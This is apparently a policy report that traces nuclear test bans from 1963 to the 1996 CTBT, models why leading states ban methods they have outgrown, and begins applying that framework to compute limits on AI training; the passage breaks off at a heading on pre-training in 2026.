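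Over the next three years, China carried out the kinds of atmospheric tests that the American Joint Chiefs had complained of losing. In October 1966 it tested a complete missile system by launching a missile with a live warhead across its own territory to the test site. On 17 June 1967 an aircraft dropped China's first full-scale hydrogen bomb, which had a yield of about 3.3 megatons. By the depth rule, an underground test of that size would have needed a hole more than 1,800 metres deep. The treaty would have prohibited both tests if China had signed it in 1963.

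China carried out its first underground test in September 1969 and its second only in 1975. It went on testing in the atmosphere until 16 October 1980, sixteen years to the day after its first explosion. On 21 March 1986 Premier Zhao Ziyang announced at a peace rally in Beijing that China would carry out no more atmospheric tests. He presented this as a contribution to disarmament, and protests from other countries and a wish for better relations with the West may well have influenced the decision. By then it barely restricted the weapon designers, who had not tested in the atmosphere for more than five years and had hydrogen bombs, missile warheads and a working underground site.

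## What happened to nuclear testing after 1963?

The United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground and, in the first years after the treaty, tested more often on average than they had in the 1950s. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. About seven in ten of all known nuclear tests took place after 1963.

### Tests before and after the treaty

The fullest year-by-year count is in Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2016*, a chapter in the yearbook of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The table splits his figures at the end of 1963 and leaves out the two bombs dropped on Japan. North Korea's sixth test and the dates of the last tests come from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

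| State | Open air, to end of 1963 | Underground, to end of 1963 | Open air, from 1964 | Underground, from 1964 | Last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 215 | 132 | 0 | 683 | September 1992 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 2 | 0 | 494 | October 1990 |
| Britain | 21 | 2 | 0 | 22 | November 1991 |
| France | 4 | 5 | 46 | 155 | January 1996 |
| China | 0 | 0 | 23 | 22 | July 1996 |
| India | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | May 1998 |
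| Pakistan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | May 1998 |
| North Korea | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | September 2017 |
| Total | 459 | 141 | 69 | 1,387 | |

The open-air columns include a few underwater tests, and the totals include safety trials and explosions for civil engineering.

In April 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission told I. F. Stone that the United States had carried out 98 tests before the treaty and 210 since. He concluded in The New York Review of Books that the country had tested more than twice as much in seven years as in the previous eighteen. But the commission had given him only the tests it had announced. The U.S. Department of Energy has since declassified the full list, which has 343 American tests by the end of 1963 and 275 in the next six years. Stone's totals were therefore wrong, but testing had sped up as he said, from about 23 tests a year between 1951 and 1958 to about 46 a year between 1964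 and 1969. As the first of his safeguards, Kennedy had promised the Joint Chiefs an aggressive underground programme, and his successors carried it out.

For the first few years, the yearly test counts support McNamara's claim that the treaty would slow the Soviet Union down. The Soviet Union carried out no tests in 1963, nine in 1964 and 18 in 1966. Over the six years to 1969 it carried out 94, about a third of the American number. By 1971 the two countries were nearly level, with 24 American tests and 23 Soviet ones, and from 1976 to 1984 the Soviet Union tested more than the United States every year. Judging by these counts, the American head start lasted about seven years, though they don't measure what designers learned.

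### Fallout

A large explosion in the open air lifts its debris into the stratosphere, where much of it stays for a year or more. The tests of 1961 and 1962 therefore produced their heaviest fallout in 1963. An American government laboratory that collected fallout around the world estimated that about 2.6 million curies of strontium-90 fell on the northern hemisphere that year. By 1967 the annual amount had dropped below 0.2 million curies.

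The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation estimated that the average person's annual dose from test fallout peaked at 0.11 millisieverts in 1963, about a twentieth of what people receive from natural sources, and fell to about 0.005 by 2000. The explosions also nearly doubled the carbon-14 in the Northern Hemisphere's air by the mid-1960s. The level then declined as the oceans and plants absorbed it.

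Part of this fall would have happened without the treaty. Both superpowers had just finished a long series of tests and might have paused anyway, as they had in 1958. But the 1958 pause lasted less than three years, and none of the three powers has tested in the open air since signing the treaty in 1963. Some fallout continued because of the 69 French and Chinese explosions after 1963, but these were little more than half as many as the 117 atmospheric tests of 1962 alone.

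Underground tests leaked, sometimes badly, but they released far less radioactivity than atmospheric tests. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that atmospheric testing in Nevada released about 12 billion curies, while underground tests there released about 25 million up to the end of 1970, most of it from the Baneberry test and three tests in 1962. Baneberry led to stricter rules, and over the next eighteen years all the underground tests together released about 54,000 curies, roughly half of one per cent of the release from a single one-kiloton explosion in the open air.

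The public had campaigned against fallout, and it got nearly everything it had asked for.

### What the weapon designers did underground

Stone called the treaty a small loophole that turned into "an enormous cavern". He was thinking mainly of the warhead for missile defence and the multiple warhead, which lets one missile attack several targets. American laboratories perfected both through underground tests in the late 1960s.

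A missile can carry only a limited weight, so designers who want to put several warheads on it must make each one small and light without losing too much yield. They do this by testing one design after another at modest yields, which an underground shaft can easily contain. Each Minuteman missile got three warheads and each Poseidon submarine missile got ten. A Poseidon warhead yielded about 40 kilotons, but ten of them could flatten somewhat more ground than a single one-megaton bomb, with 40 per cent of the energy.

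The treaty did not cause this change. According to Stone, witnesses throughout the 1963 Senate hearings already treated more explosive power per pound of warhead as the main improvement to seek. Underground tests also produced the missile-defence warhead, as McNamara had predicted. They were a good substitute for the banned tests in developing the weapons the Pentagon most wanted.

Even so, some of the losses the Joint Chiefs had listed in July 1963 proved lasting. Since 1962, nobody has set off an explosion of more than five megatons, and nobody is known to have exploded a device at high altitude. Engineers studying how an electromagnetic pulse would affect a modern power grid must still start from measurements more than sixty years old. The United States never again launched a missile with a live warhead to test whether the whole system worked.

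The State Department concedes that the treaty "did not have much practical effect on the development of nuclear weapons", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)* (2016). The historian Richard Rhodes, whom the museum also quotes, likewise thinks it did little to limit the superpowers but helped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive.

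### Did a dearer first test stop anyone?

Kennedy made much the same claim as Rhodes when he spoke on television after the negotiators finished the treaty, and Stone called the treaty the first non-proliferation pact. The argument is that a state that joins has to test underground, where even a first test costs more, and that without tests a new nuclear power would struggle to develop the high-yield weapons that ballistic missiles were then thought to need.

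India is the best test of the first part. It signed the treaty in August 1963, and its reprocessing plant was separating plutonium by the mid-1960s. On 18 May 1974 it set off its first device at the bottom of a shaft about 107 metres deep, which army engineers had dug in the Rajasthan desert. India announced a yield of 12 kilotons. Under the American depth rule, an explosion of that size needs about 280 metres of rock above it. The test left a crater, but Indian scientists reported that no radioactivity escaped.

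In 1974 India became the sixth state to test a nuclear device. It called the explosion peaceful, which made no difference under the treaty. But the test was underground and the debris apparently stayed inside the country, so India kept the promise it had made in 1963.

The ten years between India's first plutonium and its test seem to reflect political indecision more than the treaty. Indian leaders argued about whether they wanted a bomb at all until 1972, when Indira Gandhi approved the explosion. Once she agreed, the shaft was a small part of the work. The Atomic Energy Commission told Stone that American testing would cost $1,834 million over eight years, or a little over $5 million for each of roughly 350 tests. Those tests were heavily instrumented because designers wanted detailed data. A state that only wanted to know whether its device worked needed much less, and for any state the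 reactor and the plutonium plant cost far more than the shaft.

Other signatories also show that the treaty put up a low barrier:

- **Pakistan** signed in 1963 and tested in a tunnel under a mountain in May 1998, less than three weeks after India's second series. It had prepared tunnels years earlier and was waiting for a political reason to use them.
- **South Africa** joined in 1963 and dug test shafts in the Kalahari desert in the 1970s. It gave up the test under pressure from Washington and Moscow after a Soviet satellite spotted the site. It then built six bombs of a simple design without a full-scale test.
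- **Israel** signed in 1963 and has never admitted to a test. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the southern seas of the kind an atmospheric explosion makes. The Arms Control Association thinks there is strong evidence of an Israeli test with South African help, while Fedchenko notes that neither government has ever confirmed it. If it was a test, a member broke the treaty.
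- **Sweden** signed in 1963, when it was still studying a bomb of its own, and gave up the idea later in the decade. Historians usually credit the cost of the whole programme and a change in Swedish thinking about defence.

North Korea never joined the treaty, but it has tested only in tunnels. It tested twice in 2016, and most analysts put the larger test at between 12 and 25 kilotons. Detectors abroad found no radioactive trace of either one. By then, one of the poorest countries to have built a bomb could contain its tests, which American engineers had trouble doing in the 1960s.

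The evidence supports the second part of the argument better. No state that joined the treaty, apart from the original three, is known to have tested a weapon anywhere near a megaton. India claimed to have tested a hydrogen bomb in 1998, but many foreign seismologists thought the yield was too low. France and China, which did not join, both tested multi-megaton bombs within five years of the treaty. Other factors, including money and long political doubt, also held India back, so the treaty was only part of the reason. It seems to have made advanced weapons harder to develop for later nuclear states that joined, but a first bomb only slightly harder. Pressure from governments stopped South Africa from testing in 1977, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave such pressure a much firmer legal basis.

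### The 150-kiloton limit

On 3 July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits underground tests to 150 kilotons, but they did not begin to observe the limit until 31 March 1976. The delay gave designers 21 months to finish work on larger weapons. In March 1976 American designers tested so many high-yield devices that the U.S. Department of Energy introduced two new yield categories to describe them, 200 to 500 kilotons and 500 to 1,000 kilotons.

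The superpowers had again finished a series of tests just before banning tests of that kind. The limit on test size did not stop the United States from introducing larger warheads in the 1980s, including one of about 300 kilotons for a new land-based missile and one of more than 400 kilotons for a submarine missile. Designers tested them below full power and calculated how they would perform at full power. McNamara had expected designers to develop a 35-megaton warhead the same way, without atmospheric tests.

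The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty bound only the United States and the Soviet Union, so it did not hold back countries with newer nuclear programs in the way China said the 1963 treaty did. France went on testing under its Pacific atolls, and in 1992 China carried out an underground test that most seismologists put at several hundred kilotons.

Verification also delayed this treaty. In an article listed in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, Michael Krepon wrote that it was in "Senate limbo" in the 1980s because American officials suspected Soviet cheating on the yield limit. In 1988 the two governments tried out methods of measuring yield on each other's territory, during an American test in Nevada on 17 August and a Soviet test in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Both then accepted new verification rules, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990. Khrushchev had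 refused to admit a single inspector in 1963, so the change since then was mainly political.

### The last French and Chinese tests

In 1963 Washington said it preferred a ban on all tests, but it was less eager once it had a large underground programme. When the Soviet Union stopped testing in August 1985 and invited the United States to follow, the Reagan administration declined, saying it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable. In 1986 the United States carried out 14 tests and the Soviet Union none, and Moscow resumed early the next year. Kennedy's treaty may have helped delay a full ban by taking away the public's reason to demand one, though nobody can show what would have happened without it.

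The Soviet Union last tested in October 1990, and the United States in September 1992. The American moratorium also ended British testing, because Britain had no site except Nevada. In late 1993 the United Nations General Assembly asked the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva to negotiate a full ban, and talks began in January 1994.

Hall (2026), in *30 years later*, recalls that France and China strained the talks by announcing that they needed more tests before they stopped. In June 1995 the new French president, Jacques Chirac, ended a moratorium of more than three years and announced up to eight tests in the Pacific. He said France needed them to complete its newest warhead and to collect data for computer simulation. France carried out six, five in 1995 and the last on 27 January 1996, despite protests and boycotts around the Pacific.

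China tested a nuclear weapon on 8 June 1996. The same day, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (1996) said in its *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* that China would test once more before September "to ensure the safety of its nuclear weapons" and would then observe a moratorium. China carried out that test on 29 July, and the Chinese Government said in a statement that day that the country had now built "a capable and effective nuclear self-defence force".

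The July statement repeated much of what Beijing had demanded in 1963. It called on the nuclear states to bring home weapons kept abroad, support nuclear-free zones, promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and agree to destroy them all. In 1963 Beijing had refused to join a test ban without such measures. In 1996 it only appealed for them, and it signed the new treaty on 24 September, the first day it could. In the 1960s the *People's Daily* had said that China would not join even a ban that covered underground tests. By 1996 China had carried out 45 tests, enough that it could stop.

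### What replaced the explosions

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" in every environment, but the nuclear states kept a way to calculate what an explosion would do.

Laboratories build a computer model of a warhead and check it piece by piece. They use conventional explosives to squeeze real plutonium, but too little of it to sustain a chain reaction. Powerful X-ray machines photograph the implosion of a dummy warhead made with a similar metal, and giant lasers compress tiny capsules of hydrogen fuel to show how fusion begins. None of these experiments reproduces a complete explosion, so designers also check whether the model reproduces the yields and radiation recorded in old tests. The more tests a laboratory has on record, the better it can check its model. In 1996 the United States had 1,030, Russia had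 715 inherited from the Soviet Union, France had 210, Britain and China had 45 each, and India had one.

Bill Clinton made a bargain with the American military much like Kennedy's. In August 1995 he attached conditions to a full test ban, including a large programme to maintain the weapons without explosions, modern laboratories, better monitoring and a basic ability to resume testing. Three of these closely match Kennedy's safeguards, and the maintenance programme replaced the underground tests Kennedy had promised. The U.S. Department of Energy still keeps its underground site ready in case testing is in the "supreme national interest".

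### India's objection and the reply

India had called for an end to tests as early as 1954, but it refused to accept the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996. Its ambassador in Geneva, Arundhati Ghose, told the Conference on Disarmament on 20 June that the text was "shaped more by the technological preferences of the nuclear weapon states" than by disarmament. She complained that it stopped explosions but let advanced countries keep improving their weapons in laboratories. India also wanted the nuclear states to commit to a date for giving up their weapons, but they would not.

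She also objected to the rule that the treaty would take effect only after 44 listed states, including India, had ratified it. India saw this as an attempt to pressure it into joining. The conference decided by consensus, so India was able to block the text in August. Australia then took the treaty to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. Ghose told the Assembly that India would never sign the "unequal treaty", "not now, nor later".

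Supporters answer by citing the treaty's preamble, which states that ending explosions limits "the development and qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons". They argue that simulation can keep an old design working, but that no government would rely on a radically new one without testing it. They also thought that demanding disarmament by a fixed date would have ended the talks without a treaty.

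India was right that simulation was worth most to the countries that had already exploded the most, and the size of their archives makes this hard to deny. India's complaint was stronger than China's in 1963, because a country could learn to test underground in a few years but could no longer build up an archive at all. The reply to India has also held up fairly well, since for three decades the United States has kept to warheads based on designs it had already tested. American senators did not see the comprehensive test ban as favoring the United States either. The Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, partly because many members doubted that simulation could replace explosions.

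Like China in 1963, India made a fair argument against a treaty that it also had a practical need to avoid. In May 1998, twenty months after Ghose's speech, India set off five devices on two days, and Pakistan followed with its own tests the same month. India has since declared a voluntary moratorium but still has not signed the treaty.

### Where the 1996 treaty stands

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify it in July 2026, but the treaty lacks ratification from nine of the 44 states that must ratify before it takes effect, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023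 to put itself on the same footing as the United States, according to *Договор, не испытанный временем* ("A treaty untested by time"), a review of the treaty's thirty years in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has still had considerable effect. Governments carried out some two thousand tests before 1996 and fewer than a dozen since, and only North Korea is known to have tested in this century. The treaty's organisation in Vienna has built more than nine-tenths of a network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories, which detect seismic waves and sound and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The organisation's head, Robert Floyd, told Chernenko in a November 2026 interview, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* ("It worries me when states allow for a return to nuclear tests"), that Russia's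 32 stations and laboratories were still sending their data.

That month some 250 experts practised an on-site inspection in Namibia, searching for planted evidence of a secret test, according to Africanews' *La Namibie accueille un exercice international contre les essais nucléaires* (2026). Real inspections, which the negotiators of 1963 could not agree on, can take place only if the treaty takes effect.

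On 30 October 2025 President Trump said that he had told the Department of War to begin nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with those of other countries. He accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny. Jeffrey Lewis and Aaron Stein pointed out in a podcast that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so regularly without nuclear explosions. They also found that later statements by the vice president and the secretary of defence did not make clear what Trump meant (Lewis and Stein, 2025, *A Return to Nuclear Testing*). A year later Washington still had not said whether it would resume explosions. In November 2026 the Russian envoy Mikhail Ulyanov said in an interview that Moscow would answer any foreign test with proportionate measures, and that it would be "too optimistic" to rule out a return to testing (Comănescu,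 2026, *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*).

American suspicions about Chinese testing involve a technique called decoupling, in which a tester explodes a device in a large underground cavity to weaken its seismic waves. A small test may then escape notice or be mistaken for something else. In 2026 American engineers imitated such a test in Nevada, setting off conventional explosives in a cavity about 300 metres down to learn what it would look like from a distance. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, describes China's testing as an allegation, and the experiment does not show that China has tested.

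American experts have mostly argued against resuming explosive tests, with reasoning McNamara would have recognised. Losey (2025) reports in *Experts* that they agreed other countries would follow if the United States resumed full tests, and would get a chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge. China, which has conducted 45 tests, would have much more to learn from new ones than the United States would.

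## When do leaders gain by banning a method they have outgrown?

If China has more to learn from new tests than the United States, it also has more to lose from a ban on them. Giving up a method costs a state whatever the method would still have given it, less whatever it can get from the best substitute:

cost of a ban = value of the banned method − value of the best substitute

A leader with a good substitute loses little by signing, even if it could still use the method. A follower without one loses the method's whole value, which may well be higher for the follower, since states usually learn more from early tests than from later ones. Each state weighs this loss against what it expects from the ban, such as cleaner air, a calmer rivalry or a better reputation.

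### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that signing a ban on atmospheric tests brings each state a benefit of 4. The leader values atmospheric tests at 12 and underground tests at 10. The follower values atmospheric tests at 20 and cannot yet test underground.

| State | Benefit of signing | Cost of signing | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 4 | 12 − 10 = 2 | +2 |
| Follower without help | 4 | 20 − 0 = 20 | −16 |
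| Follower given a substitute worth 17, no conditions | 4 | 20 − 17 = 3 | +1 |
| Follower given the same substitute, with political conditions that cost it 5 | 4 | 3 + 5 = 8 | −4 |

The leader signs the ban and the follower refuses. A generous offer could change the follower's mind, but the conditions attached to it can cancel its value, as they probably did when Kennedy approached de Gaulle.

The example makes the third row look better than it should, because it assumes that a follower gets nothing by staying out. The leaders stop testing whether or not the follower signs, so it gets much of the benefit without signing. Suppose 3 of the 4 units of benefit come from the leaders' restraint. The follower then gets +3 by refusing and only +1 by accepting the unconditional offer, so it refuses. It would sign only if the substitute were worth more than 19. France and China were in this position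 after 1963. Their people received less fallout from American and Soviet tests, while both countries tested in the open air.

A leader might also see a follower's loss as its own gain, as McNamara did when he told senators that the treaty would slow the Soviet Union. But a ban directly restrains only the states that join it, and states are least likely to join when they have the most to lose. The 1963 treaty therefore did more to restrain states that signed before they had a weapons programme, or before they knew how much they would want one.

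The benefit of signing can change too. According to Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, leaders felt how dangerous it might be to have no agreement only after the Cuban missile crisis. Such a fright can make a ban worth signing even if the tests are as valuable as before.

### Making followers join

Leaders can also penalize refusal. In the example, a penalty of more than 16 would lead the follower to sign, but it would have to be more than 19 if the follower would otherwise benefit from the leaders' restraint without signing. Penalties also hurt the leaders through lost money, lost trade or strained alliances.

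Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, asked when leaders will accept that burden. They studied the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. Scholars had explained the treaty either as a grand bargain, which most states accepted because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers, or as a cartel, in which the superpowers forced the rest to comply. Coe and Vaynman combined the two explanations in a game-theoretic model. In their model, a few states want the bomb whatever others do, so the superpowers have to coerce them, which they can do only if most other states comply willingly.

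The American and Soviet governments also had to act together. Julia Macdonald explains in her review in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017) that this let them share the burden and kept either from exploiting the other. Coe and Vaynman found support for their predictions in data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply with the treaty. They infer that the arrangement has substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

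They say the superpowers cooperated because of trouble with newly nuclear allies, France in NATO and China in the communist bloc. This explanation is more open to dispute. Leopoldo Nuti, a historian in the same forum, thinks Soviet fear of a nuclear West Germany and the superpowers' new ability to destroy each other mattered more. Macdonald asks whether a rising China would cooperate with Washington as Moscow did. In January 2026 the Quincy Institute, an American think tank, described Russia and China as spoilers of sanctions they had once supported.

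The 1963 test ban relied on voluntary membership and had almost none of the features of a cartel. The leaders did not penalize France for staying out, and Ball expected world opinion to supply the pressure. Still, Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, sees Cold War arms control as partly a joint effort to contain challenges to American and Soviet dominance. Beijing said much the same, though Cameron thinks Washington and Moscow feared that such challenges would lead them into war with each other.

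### Paying followers not to race

Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, observe that the fewer states an agreement needs, the easier it is to reach. If a follower's consent matters, the leader may have to offer it something in return. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary working paper, model a race between a leader and a laggard towards a major technical milestone, in which each new technology may cause accidents that harm both sides. The leader can share some of its discoveries if the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous kind of technology.

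Money is a poor way to get a laggard to stop racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it will eventually be so far ahead that the laggard can no longer race, and the leader will have no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Sharing knowledge avoids both problems because it keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader stops sharing. Stafford and Trager find that such a deal can hold even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

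They also find that when the rewards for being first are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A laggard far behind cannot force the leader to make a deal, and one that is almost level presumably has too good a chance of winning to give up.

Stafford and Trager also use the Non-Proliferation Treaty as their historical case. The treaty promised civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up weapons. They write that about 40 countries could build a bomb but only nine have. They think civilian assistance was important in persuading countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to give up weapons, but they acknowledge that alliances also mattered and that critics blame this assistance for spreading weapons technology.

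Kennedy's hint to France differed from the offer in Stafford and Trager's model, in which the follower gives up the dangerous capability and receives something else. France would have given up atmospheric tests but kept the capability, since American data would have helped it build the same weapons without them. A government that objects only to fallout can make such an offer without conditions. Washington wanted the French force under NATO, which suggests that it objected at least partly to an independent French bomb.

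### What states can see

Leaders may ban a method because they can detect its use by other states, rather than because, as the argument has assumed so far, they can spare it. In 1963 either reason would have led to a ban on atmospheric tests, because other states could detect them from abroad and the United States could replace most of them underground.

Coe and Vaynman (2019) develop this explanation most fully in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They argue that a deal must give each side enough information to catch the other cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side could use it to win a war or an arms race. In many cases no level of inspection does both, and states can then limit only what they can watch with their own spies, satellites and instruments.

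In the simplest form of their model, one state promises not to arm and the other watches without inspectors. The deal can hold if

δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war. G is what the cheat gains from the new weapon, compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the effort. The factor δ, which is less than one, discounts results that come a period later. The left side is the most a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Better detection raises τ, which increases only the left side. τ was close to one for atmospheric tests, so the three powers needed no inspectors for them, but it was much lower for small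 underground tests.

Coe and Vaynman found the same pattern between the world wars. The great powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and nobody could hide one. They did not limit aircraft, since factories that built airliners could switch to bombers, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how weak its defences were. In the 1960s the superpowers failed to agree to freeze their missile forces, but they reached a similar agreement in 1972, once they could count launchers by satellite.

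Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, names three reasons for seeking agreements: disarmament, stability and advantage. He finds that policymakers have usually pursued several at once, which fits Kennedy's government well. Coe and Vaynman reply that a wish for advantage cannot explain why agreements are rare, because even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it with less effort. This answers their own question well, but leaves open whether leaders use the agreements they do reach to protect their lead. The foreword to Dodge (2026), *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, argues, by contrast, that for a century arms control has repeatedly put the United States at a disadvantage because the country trusted others to keep their word.

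Lamberth and Scharre's history of arms control supports both explanations. They find that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable, and that it helps if states can verify compliance. Although nuclear weapons are far more terrible than chemical weapons, most governments have renounced chemical weapons and kept or tolerated nuclear ones because nuclear weapons are more useful. But chemical weapons had limited value for nearly every state, whereas followers may still need a method that the leaders have outgrown.

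### Telling the two explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions when the use of a method is easy to observe but the leaders still need it or have no substitute ready.

The warship treaties support the explanation that powers limit weapons they can observe. In 1922 Britain and the United States agreed to limit battleships, even though these were still the core of their fleets. Observation can explain why the powers chose battleships, but the treaty also preserved the leaders' rank by allowing Japan only three tons of battleships for every five it allowed Britain and the United States each.

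Washington repeatedly offered a full ban, which would have ended the underground tests in which it led. This also supports the explanation based on observation. Such offers are not always sincere. Coe and Vaynman report that in the missile talks of the 1980s, American officials proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then concluded that they could not accept their own proposal. But Kennedy was willing to consider fewer inspections than his negotiators were asking for, and he would have had little reason to do so if he had been hoping for a refusal.

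The timing of Soviet acceptance is harder to explain by how easily tests could be detected. Other states could already detect most atmospheric tests in 1961, when Khrushchev first refused a limited ban, so something else must explain why he accepted one in 1963, such as the tests the Soviet Union had completed in the meantime. France and China also stopped testing in the atmosphere only when they were ready, though their tests had always been easy to detect.

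The Reagan administration's refusal to join the Soviet testing halt of 1985 is also hard to explain solely by the difficulty of detecting tests, since seismologists could by then detect far smaller explosions than in 1963. Washington accepted a full ban in the 1990s, when it was paying for a substitute for nuclear testing.

The difficulty of identifying underground tests therefore best explains why the 1963 treaty did not ban them, and substitutes help to explain when each government was ready to accept a ban. Historians could better test the first point with an American record of what Washington would have done if instruments alone could have identified every underground explosion. The charge that leaders banned only what they no longer needed would be weak if American officials planned to accept a full ban in that case, and much stronger if they planned to raise new objections. On the Soviet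 side, historians would need to know whether weapon designers told Khrushchev in 1963 that they had finished with atmospheric tests.

### Three tests for a proposed limit

Anyone judging a new limit has to do so before such records exist. The comparison of costs suggests three questions:

- Can the leaders replace the method?
- Can the followers replace it?
- Does the harm come from the method itself, or from the capability it yields?

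If both leaders and followers have a substitute, the limit does little harm to anyone. If neither has one, they will find it hard to agree, but nobody can fairly say that the limit favours the leaders. China's 1963 charge is convincing when only the leaders have a substitute.

| Limit | Could the leaders replace the method? | Could the followers? | Source of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric tests, 1963 | Mostly | France and China could not yet | Method, for fallout |
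| Underground tests above 150 kilotons, 1974 | Mostly, with smaller tests and calculation | The treaty did not bind them | Capability |
| All tests, 1996 | Largely, with simulation and old test data | India could not, with one test on record | Mainly capability |

Whether the harm comes from the method or the capability determines what leaders can do about an unfair limit. Fallout came from the method, so the 1963 ban reduced it without slowing the arms race. Leaders can then offer followers the substitute, as Kennedy partly did, and everyone still gets the cleaner air. If the harm comes from the capability, sharing the substitute spreads it. Leaders then have to limit the substitute as well, as India asked them to do in 1996 when it complained about their laboratories.

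## Which AI limits would bind only methods the leading developers have outgrown?

Limiting the leaders' substitutes, as India demanded, would be harder in AI, because developers can switch between several ways of making a system more capable. The leading developers are American, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the followers include the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Z.ai. The leaders have far more computing power. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI.

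China's 1963 complaint would apply to an AI limit if the leading developers could replace the restricted method and their followers could not. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), mentions the 1963 treaty only as a case in which governments left out what they could not easily detect. This report sorts AI limits by which developers have a substitute for the restricted method, an inference from the evidence on AI development that none of the researchers cited here have made.

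### How developers make AI systems more capable

Developers begin with pre-training, usually the largest stage. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in a vast body of writing, and software adjusts its weights, the model's internal numbers, after each error. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further. Much of this is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as maths problems and the software reinforces whatever led to correct answers. After training, developers can still get better results by using more inference-time compute, which means letting the model work longer on a problem or try many answers. With better algorithms, they can get more capability from the same amount of computing. In distillation, they train one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers also increasingly use AI systems to do AI research, such as writing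 code and running experiments.

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations, which are single calculations on decimal numbers. A compute threshold bans or regulates any training run that uses more than a set number of them. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems after training, cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who found four methods developers can use to reach frontier capabilities while staying under a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of compute at inference time.

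### Has post-training made pre-training unnecessary?

In August 2025 it looked as if the leading developers might have outgrown ever-larger training runs. Each main generation of OpenAI's GPT models had used roughly a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. On that pattern GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated that GPT-5 had probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, the model just before it, while beating it at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

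Epoch AI attributed this to post-training. Most developers had spent about a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training until around September 2024, when researchers developed new techniques for "reasoning models", which work through a problem in steps before answering. With these techniques, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and it added far less compute because post-training was so small. Epoch AI estimated that a developer could cut pre-training compute about tenfold and keep the same performance. In its illustration, a model that would have needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now needed only $20 million and $2 million. Epoch AI called the tenfold figure rough because the data were limited and the figure varied with the benchmark.

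To see how far post-training could substitute for pre-training, suppose a treaty had capped pre-training at $20 million worth of compute, and that each tripling of post-training adds as much capability as a tripling of pre-training would.

| Post-training under the cap | Total cost under the cap | Cost of matching it with extra pre-training instead |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $22 million | $22 million |
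| $6 million | $26 million | $62 million |
| $18 million | $38 million | $182 million |
| $54 million | $74 million | $542 million |
| $162 million | $182 million | $1,622 million |

The first tripling of post-training raises the total cost by less than a fifth, while the last more than doubles it. Epoch AI cited an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, which would take them to the bottom of the table in under eight months. The table also understates the difficulty of post-training, which needs many well-designed tasks that take time to build and is harder to carry out on larger models.

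Epoch AI therefore thought the growth of 2025 could not last much more than a year. It expected developers to go back to larger training runs. It also expected GPT-6 to use much more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

### Pre-training in 2026

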